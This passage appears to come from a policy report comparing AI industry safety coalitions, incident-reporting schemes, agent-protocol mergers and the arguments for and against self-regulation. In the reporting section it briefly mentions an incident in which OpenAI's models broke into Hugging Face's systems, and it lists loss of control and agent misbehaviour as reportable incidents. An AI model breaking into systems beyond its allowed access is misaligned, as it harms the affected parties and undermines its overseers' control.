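The smallest group appears to have the strictest plans and the largest group the weakest requirements, which matches the trade-off between strictness and coverage in the simplest models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appear in three of the five rows. They discussed common tests with each other but signed less specific texts with larger groups, so their own preferences cannot fully explain the difference in strictness.

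But the comparison has serious weaknesses. SAFA's members have not yet had to accept anything, and plans often become less demanding once companies must sign them. The White House and the Ditchley Foundation also influenced the other two texts. An administration that opposed new legislation might have produced a voluntary agreement even if only the three SAFA planners had attended. The groups have different purposes, and OSAA's members may want shared security tools without wanting a common rule on releasing models.

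The Joint Commitment also became more specific in December, but its six signatories stayed the same, so the size of the group cannot explain the change. Pressure from the White House task force is a likelier cause.

The best evidence that participants matter is the federal plan, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Both of their companies later signed a voluntary agreement, which Zuckerberg called "a start". We would expect this sequence if reluctant companies had weakened the norm. But Zuckerberg and Huang objected as outsiders with political influence, not as voting members of a consortium, so keeping them out of SAFA would not have removed that influence.

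Nvidia is also hard to place in either of two opposing camps. It leads OSAA, signed the Joint Commitment and reportedly accepted the Dumfries House Principles. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum and contribute code to OSAA, including Microsoft's PyRIT, a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems. IBM belongs to both OSAA and the AI Alliance. These firms could share ideas between the groups, or they could use the least demanding group's norm to argue against a stricter one.

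### Could one developer satisfy both reporting schemes?

A split would be easiest to see in incident reporting, because OSAA has proposed a scheme and SAFA's planners want to write another. If OpenAI had belonged to both coalitions when its models broke into Hugging Face, it could have filed a confidential report with SAFE and a second report in whatever form SAFA required. If their rules differed, it could have met the earlier deadline and used the longer list of reportable incidents for both.

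The two reporting schemes would conflict only if one prohibited what the other required. For example, SAFA might require members to publish details that SAFE required them to keep secret, or one scheme might forbid members to share a report with anyone else. SAFA has not published any rules, so there is no conflict yet. Two reporting schemes are therefore much easier to satisfy than two rival release thresholds.

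The law already imposes a third set of duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the subject of Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), requires frontier developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Its category for loss of control over a model requires a death or bodily injury, so a break-in that injured nobody may not fall under it. SAFE would accept such a case, so a private scheme can collect useful warnings that the law misses. But it should not stop a developer from telling the authorities what the law requires.

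The greater problem with having two schemes may be that neither receives enough reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in a popular agent tool causes six incidents in a year, and that analysts need four reports to recognise a pattern. Analysts at a single exchange would find the fault. If the reports were split evenly between two exchanges, analysts at both would miss it, even if every company had complied with a reporting rule. The companies could avoid this by using a common format and letting the exchanges share reports with the names removed.

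The two groups should find it easier to agree on a common format, which is partly a compatibility standard, than on when to delay a release. But they may still disagree about what the format should cover. SAFE is for cybersecurity incidents, agent misbehaviour and near misses, while SAFA's planners have a broader remit that could include, for example, a model's help with a biological weapon.

### Why rival agent protocols came together

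Many of the same companies did combine their work on protocols for AI agents. These protocols let agents from different makers exchange tasks or connect to outside software. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google released a competing design, Agent2Agent, in April. Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation in June, and IBM's team merged its protocol into Agent2Agent in August.

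Anthropic had released another protocol, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024. It mainly connects models to tools and data, so it complements Agent2Agent more than it competes with it. OpenAI and Google adopted the Model Context Protocol in 2025. That December, Anthropic donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is also part of the Linux Foundation.

Incentives explain much of why companies agree on shared protocols more readily than on safety rules. A software company supporting two protocols does extra work, and an agent that uses the less popular one can reach fewer partners. IBM gained access to a larger network by giving up its separate design, but a developer gains no such network by adopting a rival's stricter safety rule.

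The Linux Foundation also hosts OSAA. The foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* presents it as a neutral host where competitors can work on shared infrastructure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted the foundation as a host for agent protocols but had not joined OSAA by August 2026, so a neutral host does not seem to be enough to attract them. OSAA's support for open models may have put them off, or they may have preferred to wait for SAFA. OSAA was also only days old in early August, while the protocols took months to come together, so the companies may still join.

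### The case for and against self-regulation

Supporters of industry self-regulation argue that developers know their models best and can act sooner than a legislature. The Joint Commitment set deadlines nine weeks after its signing, while Congress remained deadlocked on AI. Hassabis also wants industry to provide most of a standards body's money, because large-scale tests need expensive computing power and highly paid specialists. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the commitment as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions open.

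A modest norm may be a gain if the realistic alternative is no norm. It could also help prepare for a law by testing audit methods and training auditors. Hassabis proposed a sequence that fits this argument because it starts with voluntary sharing, but no company has to accept the later, compulsory stage.

Critics reply that developers have little reason to adopt measures that mostly benefit others. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Responsible Care failed to solve the same problem with pollution in its early years.

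Another objection is that outsiders cannot comply with a norm they cannot read. In August 2026, the White House discussed a framework for frontier models with the largest companies and kept the text private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Publishing the text would let smaller developers read it, but it would not give them a say in what the norm requires.

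Some critics also worry that a new body will make policymakers think the problem is under control. One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern without solving the underlying problem. So far the Joint Commitment has not ended the demand for legislation. In December, Bill Gates asked Congress to create a separate AI regulator, and LaCasse reports that lawmakers expect new debates on AI safety in the next Congress.

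Supporters can cite FINRA as an industry-funded body that disciplines its members, while critics can point out that its members are legally required to join and that a government agency supervises its decisions. The nuclear industry's INPO similarly worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. SAFA would resemble these bodies more closely if a government or an insurer acted on its findings, but nobody has announced such an arrangement.
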